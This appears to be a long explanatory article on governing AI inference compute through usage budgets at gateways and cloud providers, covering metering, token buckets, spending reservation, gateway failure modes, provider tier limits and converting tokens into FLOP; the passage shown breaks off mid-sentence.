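# Governing AI compute through usage budgets at gateways and cloud providers

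## What a usage budget is and why it might govern compute

A usage budget is a cap on how much AI service one API key, team or account may use over a set period. Companies set the cap in dollars, chip-hours or tokens, which are the pieces of text (often parts of words) that language models process and providers bill for. They set these caps for commercial reasons. A firm that gives its programmers an AI coding tool wants to avoid unexpectedly high monthly bills, and a company that sells access to a model wants to keep any single customer from using up its capacity.

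Enforcing a cap requires a running count of how much each user has used, and governments that want to oversee advanced AI have no such count of their own. Compute governance, the attempt to steer AI through the hardware it runs on, depends on measuring compute, which is the amount of calculation a computer performs. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition. If the count behind a commercial budget tracked compute closely enough, regulators could learn who uses how much from meters that companies already run.

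### One request, from an employee's tool to a chip

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug. Her employer runs a gateway, a server between its applications and the model providers that checks, routes and counts requests. In the setup Anthropic documents, Claude Code sends her request to the gateway with a credential unique to her, such as an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller). The gateway confirms her identity, applies her employer's budget rules, and forwards the request with a separate credential that the employer holds and uses for all forwarded traffic.

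The request goes to a model provider, a company that sells access to a running model. This may be Anthropic or a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, which offer Anthropic's models as well as renting out computers. The provider checks the employer's account against its limits and runs the model on specialised chips in a data centre. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. The provider then returns the reply with a usage record. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed ways of governing AI at the point of use and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all give customers token counts for each request, including a separate count of reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer. If the provider rents its chips, a cloud company also bills the provider for the same work by the chip-hour.

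The request can therefore pass three meters, and the one at the gateway records the most detail. LiteLLM, a gateway product with an open-source version, counts the cost of each request against a key, a user, a team and an organisation at once, according to its *Role-based Access Controls (RBAC)*, and blocks the request if any of them is over budget. A programmer with $50 left in her own budget is still blocked if her team has spent its budget. How much the record shows depends on how the company assigns keys. Anthropic advises one key per developer, because use of a shared key can't be attributed to a person. LiteLLM also offers service-account keys for production software, whose spending is recorded under the team and not under any individual.

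The model provider meters usage more coarsely. OpenAI sets rate limits, which cap requests or tokens per minute or per day, for organisations and projects, not for individual users. It also approves a monthly usage limit for each organisation. Customers can add their own limits, and OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while traffic continues, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, along with spending caps for an organisation or a workspace inside it. When a customer runs a gateway, requests from two thousand programmers can reach the provider under a single account.

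A cloud provider that rents out bare chips knows who the renter is, how many chips the renter holds and for how long, but it does not count tokens.

| Where metering happens | Usual unit | Whose name is on the record | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's gateway | Dollars or tokens | Key, user, team | The customer |
| Model provider's API | Tokens, requests, dollars | Customer's organisation, project or workspace | The model provider |
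| Cloud chip rental | Chip-hours | The company renting the chips | The cloud provider |

This arrangement is awkward for a regulator because the record that names individual people belongs to the customer, the party the regulator would most want to check. The cloud provider's record is more independent but identifies only the renter. If the renter is a model provider with a million customers, the regulator can't learn anything about those customers from the chip-hours.

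### Why compute governance began with training

Hardware attracts regulators because it is physical. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that it differs from other inputs to AI, such as data and algorithms, in three ways: outsiders can detect it, its owner can keep others from using it, and anyone with access can quantify it. A few firms also control the supply.

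Training, the long computation that produces a model, suited this approach well. Ansari describes a few large laboratories each running a few enormous jobs, whose results defined the frontier. Each job needed thousands of chips in one place, so it was hard to hide, and it ended with a single total in FLOP. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States therefore wrote thresholds in training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that such thresholds are attractive because they pick out a handful of possibly dangerous systems and leave the great majority of models alone. Regulating the systems themselves also avoids having to monitor how people use them.

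### Why inference now matters

Training is largely a one-time expense, while inference costs continue for as long as anyone uses the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, before chatbots had a mass audience. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference for customers and research and development, which includes training; a year earlier, research and development had the larger share. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

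Inference compute matters to a safety regulator because using more of it makes the same model more capable. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential scaling, in which a model reasons for longer along one line, from parallel scaling, in which it makes many independent attempts and a procedure picks the best or takes a vote. A team of agents can do both at once, with each agent working at length while the others try something else.

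The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limit in published tests. The tests covered software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model could summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up, and could resubmit answers. The researchers also drew on AISI's cybersecurity tests, which had budgets of up to 100 million tokens. On several of the tests, scores kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

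AISI's summary, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the cybersecurity results in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models had an 80% chance of finishing work that takes a skilled person roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of finishing work that takes about 14 hours. Across the cyber and software tasks AISI analysed, agents needed more tokens for work that would take a person longer: thousands for a minute's work, millions for an hour's, and billions for a week's.

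Probably the strongest reason to take budgets seriously as a policy tool is that, if long tasks need many tokens, a cap on an account's tokens also roughly limits the length of task the account can complete. But some newer models solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, so a fixed cap permits more each year. The link between tokens and task length also has support only in cyber and software work, where an agent can check whether its code runs or its attack succeeds. In the cyber tests, the researchers told the models when they had succeeded. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

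Ord drew the consequence for training thresholds before most of this evidence existed. He offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute, those four orders of magnitude improve its performance about as much as 2.8 orders of magnitude of extra training compute. The model then performs about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, but its actual training compute is still far below the legal thresholds.

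Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the worry against benchmark data and found it overstated. Gains from inference shrink and then level off in every period he examined, and models with more training compute score higher at any given number of inference tokens. He estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which agrees with Ord's 0.7. (The token counts he gives for one test, 1.6 million against 111,300, imply a figure nearer 1.2.) The disagreement is over how far inference can substitute for training. On most of the tests he examined, models can use more tokens before gains level off than they could a year or two ago. On this evidence, a training threshold is still useful, but it leaves out a growing part of what determines capability.

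Measuring inference as well would fill that gap, but Ord expects this to be difficult too. The threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, which he calls a different and more challenging kind of rule. A usage budget is this kind of rule. Inference is also harder to find than training because it can be spread across many smaller data centres, so a regulator needs help from the companies that provide it.

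### Compute providers as regulatory intermediaries

Banks keep records of their customers, check identities and refuse suspicious transactions on the state's behalf. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers do something similar for AI, in four roles.

As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft. Most can already stop opportunistic thieves, but not determined, well-funded experts. As record keepers, they would retain high-level information about who used how much computing power. Heim and colleagues rate this highly feasible because providers already collect such data for billing. As verifiers, they would check customers' claims about who they are, whether a job is training or inference, and how much compute it took. Providers can probably do all of that for large jobs today, but they cannot confirm what code or data a customer used without looking at it. As enforcers,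 they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. They already do this routinely for whole accounts.

None of the roles requires a provider to send everything to the government. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have the provider keep the records and hand them over only in response to a violation or a legal demand. Providers would report proactively in cases such as very large training runs.

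A usage budget closely fits part of this scheme. The running count is a record, and the cap already enforces a limit automatically. Security is a separate matter. A budget is weakest at verification, because a count kept for billing comes with no proof that it is right.

Heim and colleagues, however, were writing about compute providers, not token budgets. They define a compute provider as a firm that rents out hardware flexible enough for customers to run what they like on it. In a footnote, they exclude services that offer ready-made models, though they allow that the same four roles could help if governments wished to regulate those services. Most inference customers buy such a service, so applying the argument to token budgets extends it to a different kind of company, with far more customers.

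Ansari makes that extension explicitly. He rates token accounting for each request, authenticated accounts and rate limits as "currently deployable", and says providers could change how much inference customers can run by changing quotas, without any new infrastructure. The rating means only that a major provider already runs such systems commercially. Ansari finds none of his twenty mechanisms adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. In his account, a training customer is a large, identifiable firm that commits to a long job, whereas inference consists of a great many small requests, many of them from software. Privacy is also a greater concern with inference because the users may be private individuals, although counting tokens does not require anyone to read the requests.

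### Three conditions for a budget to stand in for compute

A budget would have to meet three conditions before a regulator could use it as a verifiable proxy for compute.

The count in a usage budget must track compute. A large model uses more compute per token than a small one, and dollars are an even less stable unit. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one standard collection of tests falls about 73-fold a year, so a spending cap that is tight in January may be loose by December.

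An outsider must be able to check the count of tokens used. A provider that bills by the token has a motive to overcount. If a law imposed duties on heavy users, the provider and its customer could both gain from undercounting, and the customer would no longer have a reason to complain about errors.

A usage budget must count all of a user's consumption in one total. Heim and colleagues warn that developers could evade rules by splitting training or deployment among several providers, and they call for standard reports that can be added together. Repeated sampling is easy to split because independent attempts can run under different API keys. LiteLLM can total a person's spending within one gateway, and OpenAI can total an organisation's use of its own models, but neither figure includes what the same customer buys elsewhere.

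## How a gateway or provider meters and enforces a budget

All three conditions concern a count that a company's software keeps while it serves traffic, so the design of that software matters. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) give an unusually detailed account of the gateway they built at PayPal, the payments company. In September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, from coding tools to customer phone calls. It carried about 200 billion tokens a day to more than 100 models from several providers.

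At PayPal, two programs share most of the work. A control service looks up who the caller is, which models they may use and how much they have spent, and makes the decisions that depend on this information. A filter inside the proxy (the server that all traffic passes through) translates requests into each provider's format and counts tokens. PayPal separated the two because one reply can arrive in thousands of small pieces, and waiting for another program to handle each piece would slow the reply down.

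### A request through PayPal's gateway

A developer's request goes through these steps:

1. The control service reads the developer's internal credential and works out who is calling.
2. It reads the name of the model from the request and checks that this person may use it.
3. It obtains the credential that the provider will accept.
4. It compares the person's recorded spending with every budget rule that applies, and rejects the request if a cap has run out.
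5. The filter translates the request and the proxy forwards it to the provider.
6. As the reply streams back, the filter passes each piece on and picks out the token counts.
7. When the reply ends, the control service prices the request and adds the cost to the person's running totals.

The counts in step 6 come from the provider's own reply, so the gateway's ledger is only as honest as the provider. The price in step 7 is a sum over kinds of token:

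cost = Σ (number of tokens of kind k × price of kind k)

PayPal distinguishes input, output, reads from the provider's cache of recently processed prompts, and two kinds of writes to that cache. Some models also have higher rates for very long prompts. As an example, suppose new input tokens cost $5 per million, cached tokens $0.50 and output tokens $25. A coding request with 2,000 new input tokens, 100,000 cached tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost $0.01 + $0.05 + $0.025, or 8.5 cents.

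PayPal keeps a separate total for each person, each model and each day, week or month. A budget has no counter of its own. It is a rule that adds up some of these totals and divides by a cap:

share used = (the person's spending on the covered models in the current period) ÷ cap

When someone has used up a budget, the gateway blocks their further requests to the models it covers. It can also pause the person's access for some hours or send a warning, and a typical rule emails people when they have used 90% of the budget. Someone who has used up the budget for one expensive family of models can still use other models.

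A new rule covers spending from earlier in the same period because the totals already exist. An administrator who sets a cap on the 20th of the month can apply it to everything spent since the 1st. This would help a regulator, who could define a new class of models and get a total for it without waiting for a new count.

The budget totals have two gaps, though. They are in dollars, and token counts appear only in a separate usage record, where each row lists one request's caller, model, tokens of each kind and cost. The per-person budgets also leave out applications. A customer-service system that calls a model under its own credential appears in the usage record, but the budget rules that Sasidharan and colleagues set out apply to people. The 200 billion tokens a day include usage by both people and applications.

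Putting a gateway in the path adds little delay. In PayPal's benchmark, it added a median of 4 milliseconds per request at more than 2,200 requests a second, on two small servers. The test included identifying the caller and routing the request but not counting tokens in replies, so full metering adds somewhat more.

### Token buckets and monthly windows

Limits over short periods usually rely on an algorithm called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are units of allowance, which can stand for requests or dollars as well as pieces of text. The bucket holds at most B units and refills at a steady rate r. If it held L(t₀) units after the last request, then at a later time t it holds

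L(t) = min(B, L(t₀) + r × (t − t₀))

The server admits a request if the bucket holds enough to cover it, and then subtracts the cost.

Anthropic limits its API this way. A limit of 2 million input tokens a minute refills at about 33,000 tokens a second, so a customer who has just emptied the bucket can send a 100,000-token prompt three seconds later. Over any time T, a customer can use at most B + rT tokens, the bucket's capacity plus what refills. If the bucket holds a full minute's allowance, the maximum is 4 million tokens in the first minute and 2 million a minute after that. Anthropic warns that it may enforce limits over shorter intervals, for instance 60 requests a minute as one a second, which is equivalent to using a smaller bucket.

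Some gateways refill a budget in steps. In agentgateway, an open-source product, the administrator sets the budget's capacity, the size of each refill and the time between refills. One example in agentgateway's *Budget and spend limits* adds 5,000 tokens every hour.

Monthly budgets more often use a fixed window, which resets the spending total to zero on a set date. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* gives the reset time for a key's 30-day window as midnight UTC on the first of the month. A person with a $100 monthly cap can therefore spend $100 on the last evening of one month and another $100 the next morning. To prevent that, an administrator can set two windows on the same key, such as $10 a day and $100 a month.

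### Which cap applies when several do

Because a request normally needs room under every cap that covers it, the caller can spend only the smallest amount left:

available = min(left for the organisation, left for the team, left for the user, left for the key)

A caller can spend no more than the smallest balance left in any budget that applies to it. If a key has $40 left, its owner $25, the team $300 and the organisation $12, the caller can spend $12. Providers' own limits nest in the same way. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists separate error codes for spending limits on an organisation, a project and an API key. Anthropic lets an organisation give its workspaces limits that add up to more than its own, but the organisation's limit still applies. Two workspaces limited to 30,000 input tokens a minute each, in an organisation limited to 40,000, can't use more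 than 40,000 between them.

LiteLLM makes an exception to the rule when a key belongs to a team. It enforces the team's budget and any allowance the person has within the team, but ignores the person's own budget. A developer who has used up a $50 personal cap can therefore keep working with a team key.

LiteLLM tried to close this gap in 2026 and quickly gave up. Version 1.94.0 applied the personal cap to team keys as well. According to the release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.94.1*, anyone who had passed a personal cap then found every request on a team key refused, even when the team had money left. The same check ran on the administration pages, so these people also got an empty dashboard. The patch restored the old rule and removed the setting that had let companies opt out of the new one. (The budget documentation dates the removal to version 1.95.0.)

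The old rule makes commercial sense, since a team that has paid for capacity wants its members to be able to use it. But it means that a personal budget in LiteLLM does not cap the person's total use, and a regulator would want that cap. A paid feature comes closer by capping a user's spending on one model across all the keys that user owns.

At PayPal, a business unit can get approval for a higher cap that replaces the company-wide one for that unit. Suppose the company allows $200 a month per person for a family of models and one unit has approval for $300. A member of that unit who has spent $250 can continue, although a rule that applied the strictest cap would have stopped her. Central administrators can lock a maximum that no unit may exceed. People enrolled in a trial of a new model or budget can come under the trial's rules instead. An auditor therefore needs the overrides and trial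 lists, as well as the company-wide cap, to know what any one person could spend.

### Why spending overshoots, and how reservation prevents it

A gateway can count the tokens in a prompt before sending it, but the length of the reply is unknown until the model finishes. A model asked to fix a bug may answer in a paragraph or reason for 50,000 tokens first. If the gateway charges only after the reply arrives, a request can exceed the budget before the gateway charges for it.

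Overspending is small when requests run one at a time, but it grows when they overlap. Suppose a key has a $100 budget with $99 already spent, and its owner sends 50 requests at the same moment, each costing up to $2. The gateway lets all 50 through because it checks each one before the cost of any other has been recorded, when the total is still $99. If every request costs the full $2, the final total is $99 + 50 × $2 = $199, almost twice the budget.

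To avoid this, the gateway can set aside the highest possible cost of a request before sending it. Let H be the cap, S the spending already charged and P the amount set aside for requests still running. The procedure is:

1. Work out the maximum cost q of the request: the price of its input plus the price of the longest reply allowed.
2. In a single indivisible step, check whether S + P + q is more than H. If it is, reject the request. Otherwise add q to P.
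3. Send the request, with the longest allowed reply as a hard limit.
4. When the actual cost c arrives, subtract q from P and add c to S.
5. If the connection breaks and the cost is unknown, leave q in P until someone can establish what happened.

As long as c never exceeds q, S can never exceed H. In the example, the first request would bring the total to $101, so the gateway rejects it and the 49 that follow, and the key's total stays at $99. If the owner limits reply length so that each request can cost at most 20 cents, the gateway admits five at once and holds back the rest.

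*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this procedure for agents under attack. An attacker who controls a web page or a tool can run up an agent's bill by feeding it huge outputs or endless errors. The paper's gateway counts tokens instead of dollars and verifies each result before releasing it. The guarantee assumes that c stays below q. If a usage receipt shows more than the reserved amount, the gateway stops the run and treats the excess as an infrastructure fault.

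In step 2, making the operation indivisible matters as much as making the reservation. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study of budget failures in AI agents, tested what happens when one agent hands work to several others that share a budget. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when they could all read the balance before any of them had updated it, and in none when the program locked the balance during each check.

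Reservation ties up money that most requests never use. Khan's default method set aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though only 2.5 times in the median case. A user near the cap will therefore have requests refused while there is still money in the budget. Counting the input exactly brought the ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Khan also notes that billed usage can exceed the supposed maximum, because some providers charge for reasoning tokens that the caller's limit on output length does not cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own setting for how long the model may reason, and using reservation as a backup. This exception matters more as reasoning makes up a larger share of what customers buy.

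Gateways differ in whether they reserve part of the budget before running a request. LiteLLM does so by default, basing the amount on the caller's limit on reply length or, if there is none, the model's own maximum. It cannot do this for batch jobs, where the customer submits a file of requests to run later, because the prompts are not visible to the gateway at submission. Instead, it records the cost of a batch job when the job finishes. PayPal's gateway checks recorded spending before a request and charges after the reply, and Sasidharan and colleagues describe no reservation in between.

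Providers' spending caps lag too. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit while the new state spreads through its systems. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay at about ten minutes, and the customer pays for the excess. Google also limits how much a project can spend in any ten minutes, from $10 in the lowest paid tier to $200 in the highest, which limits the overshoot. A project in the top tier that sets its own cap at $100 could still end the month at around $300.

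Overshoot does no harm if a regulator only wants a record of usage, because the late charges still reach the ledger. It matters when someone relies on the cap to keep an account below a given amount of work. In that case, it is safest to assume that a cap that doesn't reserve budget in advance will stop the account somewhere above the stated figure.

### What goes wrong in practice

Khan's study mainly catalogues budget overruns that users of agent software reported in public. Khan searched the issue trackers of 21 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Each project had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either offered a budget setting or had a report of cost overruns. Of 167 candidate reports from 2023 to 2026, Khan kept 110, of which 63 were confirmed overruns. Most of the rest were requests for budget features or developers' admissions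 that such features were missing.

A second person labelled the reports independently. The two labellers agreed closely on the type of report, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed only moderately on what had caused each problem, with a kappa of 0.44, so the counts below are rough.

| Pattern | Reports out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
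| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 |
| Prompts that kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data that multiplied costs | 13 |
| No budget feature at all | 12 |
| Work handed to many agents at once | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflated prompts | 6 |

Most of the losses were modest. The largest loss to one user was about $2,150, and a user of Claude Code lost $235 in four days. In one report, a component for observing an agent used as many as 2 million tokens in a single call.

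Khan found no case in which a cap prevented an overrun before somebody had paid for it. This is weak evidence of how often caps work, since people rarely file a bug report about a budget that worked. Khan claims only that the problem recurs across independent projects. Similar reports appeared in 12 of 20 popular agent projects chosen without searching for cost problems, although only one person labelled the reports.

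The catalogue is more useful for showing where overruns start. Simultaneous requests, as in the $99 example, make up a small share of its cases. More often, an agent repeats a failing step or carries an ever longer history, and nothing between it and the provider adds up the cost. Many of these projects limited only the number of steps, which controls cost poorly because one step may use a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. Khan tested a step limit on a looping agent with a budget of about half a cent, and on one provider the agent spent almost 14 times that amount.

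In the same test, tools that tracked dollars exceeded the budget by one call and then stopped. LiteLLM was among them, but its documentation now describes reservation as the default, so the result probably no longer holds for LiteLLM. Khan's remedy, a budget type for Rust, never exceeded the budget. Neither did a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimate, which suggests that in simple cases reserving the money prevents overspending and the choice of programming language hardly matters.

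### When part of the meter fails

Every component of a gateway eventually fails, so its designers have to choose whether traffic then stops (failing closed) or continues unmetered (failing open).

PayPal's gateway fails closed on access and spending. It rejects requests if the control service is down or if an error occurs while it evaluates the access rules. Errors in evaluating the budget rules also block requests once PayPal is enforcing those rules. If a use requires a scan for personal or payment data, the gateway stops the request when the scan cannot finish. Traffic continues if the metrics service fails, because that service is only used for monitoring. If an update to the rules fails to load, the gateway keeps the last working version, and it won't start with an invalid configuration.

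PayPal first runs new budgets in what it calls shadow mode, in which the gateway calculates and logs how much of the budget each person has used but blocks nobody. This keeps a badly written rule from disrupting thousands of developers. A budget that appears in the configuration with accurate usage figures may therefore not be enforced yet.

PayPal's control service at first placed each usage record in a queue in memory. Records were lost without any trace when the queue was full, when retries ran out, when a server shut down and when a client disconnected early. PayPal then moved the record to the proxy's access log, which the proxy writes for every request, including blocked and interrupted ones. A crash can still lose a few seconds of entries. Each entry carries an identifier that the gateway generates and the client cannot forge, so the company can remove duplicates.

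An entry for an interrupted reply may lack a full token count. Providers usually send the count at the end, and Khan notes that they may leave it out when the client cancels.

By default, LiteLLM enforces no budgets unless the company connects a database. Without one, the gateway has no spending total to compare with the company-wide cap, so it skips the check and keeps serving requests, logging one warning at startup. Budgets for keys, users and teams are unavailable because the gateway needs the database to recognise the keys.

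Large installations run several copies of the gateway alongside a database and keep a shared running total in Redis, a fast in-memory store. If Redis restarts from an old snapshot, the total can be too low, and spending on a key may exceed its cap until a comparison with the database corrects the total. Rate limits also loosen when Redis is unreachable, because each copy then counts requests separately. A limit of 2 requests a minute across five copies becomes a limit of 10. Administrators can turn on stricter settings that make the gateway refuse any request whose budget or rate limit it cannot verify. LiteLLM leaves these settings off by default, and for budgets it does so to limit load on the database.

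By default, LiteLLM skips budget checks for any model whose price the administrator has set to zero. LiteLLM suggests using this to let people who have used up their budgets switch to free or self-hosted models. A company could therefore run a large open model on its own chips all month without any budget limiting the compute it uses.

The two products serve different customers, and PayPal's engineers built theirs for a regulated financial company. The comparison shows that, to an outsider, the existence of a budget is weak evidence that usage is limited. Whether the budget limits usage depends on the database, the enforcement mode, the failure settings and the price list, all of which the customer controls.

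### What providers currently allow

Providers sort their API customers into tiers and publish a monthly spending cap and a rate limit for each. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI date from November 2026. Google listed its monthly caps in April and its ten-minute limits in May.

| Provider and tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly cap | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 500,000 input and 100,000 output tokens a minute |
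| Anthropic Build | Same | $1,000 | 1.5 million input and 300,000 output tokens a minute |
| Anthropic Scale | Same | $200,000 | 4 million input and 800,000 output tokens a minute |
| OpenAI Free | Being in a supported country | $100 | Varies by model |
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | 1 million tokens a minute |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 | 4 million tokens a minute |
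| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | 40 million tokens a minute |
| Google Tier 1 | Active billing account | $250 | $10 per ten minutes |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, then 3 days | $2,000 | $50 per ten minutes |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, then 30 days | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | $200 per ten minutes |

Anthropic's rates are for its Claude Fable 5 models, and OpenAI's are for Astra, Sol and Terra. Anthropic publishes its three sets of rates without tier names, and the table matches them to the tiers in ascending order.

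These caps are generous compared with the 50 million tokens with which the best models usually finished 14-hour tasks in AISI's cybersecurity tests. A customer who has bought $5 of credit from OpenAI can process 50 million tokens in 50 minutes. The $500 monthly cap covers that many tokens at any average price up to $10 per million. A customer reaches the $200,000 tier after buying only $500 of credit in total. The tiers protect providers against fraud and unpaid bills. A regulator who wanted to keep unknown customers away from long tasks would have to set much lower caps.

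The table doesn't cover the heaviest users, whose limits are set in private contracts. Anthropic has a Custom tier with no monthly cap, where customers agree on their limits with its staff. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers large companies capacity on top of their rate limits, priced in dollars per minute. PayPal's 200 billion tokens a day average about 139 million a minute, more than three times the highest OpenAI rate in the table, although PayPal spreads them over several providers and its own machines.

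The published rates are also hard to compare because each company counts usage differently. OpenAI counts a request's maximum reply length towards the rate limit even if the reply is short. Anthropic counts output only as the model produces it, and for most purposes doesn't count cached input. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache.

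## Converting tokens, spending and chip-hours into compute

Comparing a usage budget with a legal threshold requires converting its tokens, dollars or chip-hours into FLOP. The usual conversion counts each token as two FLOP for every parameter in the model (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). This rule is easy to derive and works well for short texts, but it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the long, heavily cached requests that coding agents send.

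### Two operations per parameter

Nearly all of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. To process a token, the model turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. A matrix that turns n numbers into m numbers has m × n parameters. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the model adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2mn operations for the matrix. Over all the matrices, this gives

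FLOP per token ≈ 2N

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that the model uses to look up each token's list of numbers.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted 2N FLOP per token for a forward pass and 6N for training, where N is the number of parameters. Training takes three times as much compute because it adds a backward pass to calculate how to adjust each parameter, and that pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. The two figures are easy to confuse. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates the energy that inference uses, applies the 6N figure to inference, so its compute totals are three times those from the 2N rule.

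Input tokens pass through the same matrices as output tokens and take about as much compute. Some published formulas omit them. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, for example, apply 2N only to output tokens. This works for a short question with a long answer but misses most of the compute when an agent reads a large codebase and changes one line.

### Corrections to the rule

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks, known as experts, and a small router picks a few of them per token. N should then count only the active parameters. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the formula

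active N = attention parameters + expert parameters × (experts used ÷ experts available) + output-layer parameters

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but activates only about 37 billion of them for each token, according to IntuitionLabs' *DeepSeek's Low Inference Cost Explained*. Using the total in the rule would overestimate compute by a factor of about 18.

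Long contexts push the error the other way. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it, involves arithmetic that uses no parameters at all, so 2N misses it. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds a term for it:

FLOP per token = 2N + 4 × layers × width × L

L is the number of tokens already in the context, and width is the number of attention heads times the size of each. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this term because their models read only 1,024 tokens at a time. For a conventional model with 100 billion parameters, all active, in 83 layers of width 10,000, the rule gives 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Attention adds another 2 × 10¹¹ when the context reaches 60,000 tokens, and 3.3 × 10¹¹ at 100,000. In smaller models, attention becomes the larger share at shorter contexts. *DiffuMamba* (2025) puts it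 at about 83% of the FLOP per token in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 65,000 tokens of context.

The size of this correction depends on the model's design. *UNREAL* (2026), a paper on handling long documents, counts the term only for layers that attend to the whole context, since some newer layers use the same amount of compute per token however long the text is. DeepSeek-V3 saves memory by storing a compressed version of its context, but Erdil calculates that this quadruples the arithmetic needed for attention when the model generates text.

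Caching matters more than any of this for coding agents. When a prompt repeats text from an earlier request, the provider can reuse stored results and skip most of the calculation. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a benchmark from a research firm that covers AI chips, replays real coding sessions and finds that the cache supplies most of each request. The coding request discussed earlier has 2,000 new input tokens, 100,000 cached ones and 1,000 output tokens. On the 100-billion-parameter model, multiplying all 103,000 tokens by 2N gives 2.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The model actually processes only 3,000 tokens, each at about 5.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP because of the long context, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in total. The simple method's estimate is therefore about 13 times too high, even though it leaves out attention.

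A reasoning token takes as much compute as any other output token, and it lengthens the context for every token that follows. If the same model reasons for 50,000 tokens after a short prompt, multiplying by the weight matrices takes 10¹⁶ FLOP and attention adds another 4 × 10¹⁵. If the user sees only a 500-token answer, an estimate from the visible text alone would capture less than 1% of the compute, so the conversion has to start from the provider's full token count.

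Even the full count misses work that a provider does behind the scenes. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses at once, keeping those up to the first mistake. The reply arrives sooner, but the rejected guesses have used compute and never appear in it. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) derives the average increase in operations:

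increase = (1 − α)(γc + γ + 1) ÷ (1 − α^(γ+1))

In this formula, γ is the number of tokens guessed at a time, α is the chance that the large model accepts each guess, and c is the small model's operations per token as a fraction of the large model's. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for Llama models. With four guesses at a time and a small model that uses 5% as many operations per token, generating the output takes 1.3 to 1.9 times as many operations as the token count implies. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes a system that also prepares guesses for several possible outcomes of the check, then discards most of them.

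A definition of compute has to account for number formats. A provider can store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits or reduce them to 8, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The number of operations stays at 2N, but Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit formats and twice that in 8-bit ones, so the same work needs half the chip time. Some 8-bit formats use integers, and a law that counted only floating-point operations would miss them. Heim and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations of any kind.

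*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these corrections in one formula, with separate terms for attention, experts and the lengths of prompt and reply. The formula requires the number and type of layers, their width, the number of experts and the size of the vocabulary. These values were available because all 19 models tested were open.

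### What a token budget amounts to

For a rough total, the plain rule is often enough. A billion tokens cost

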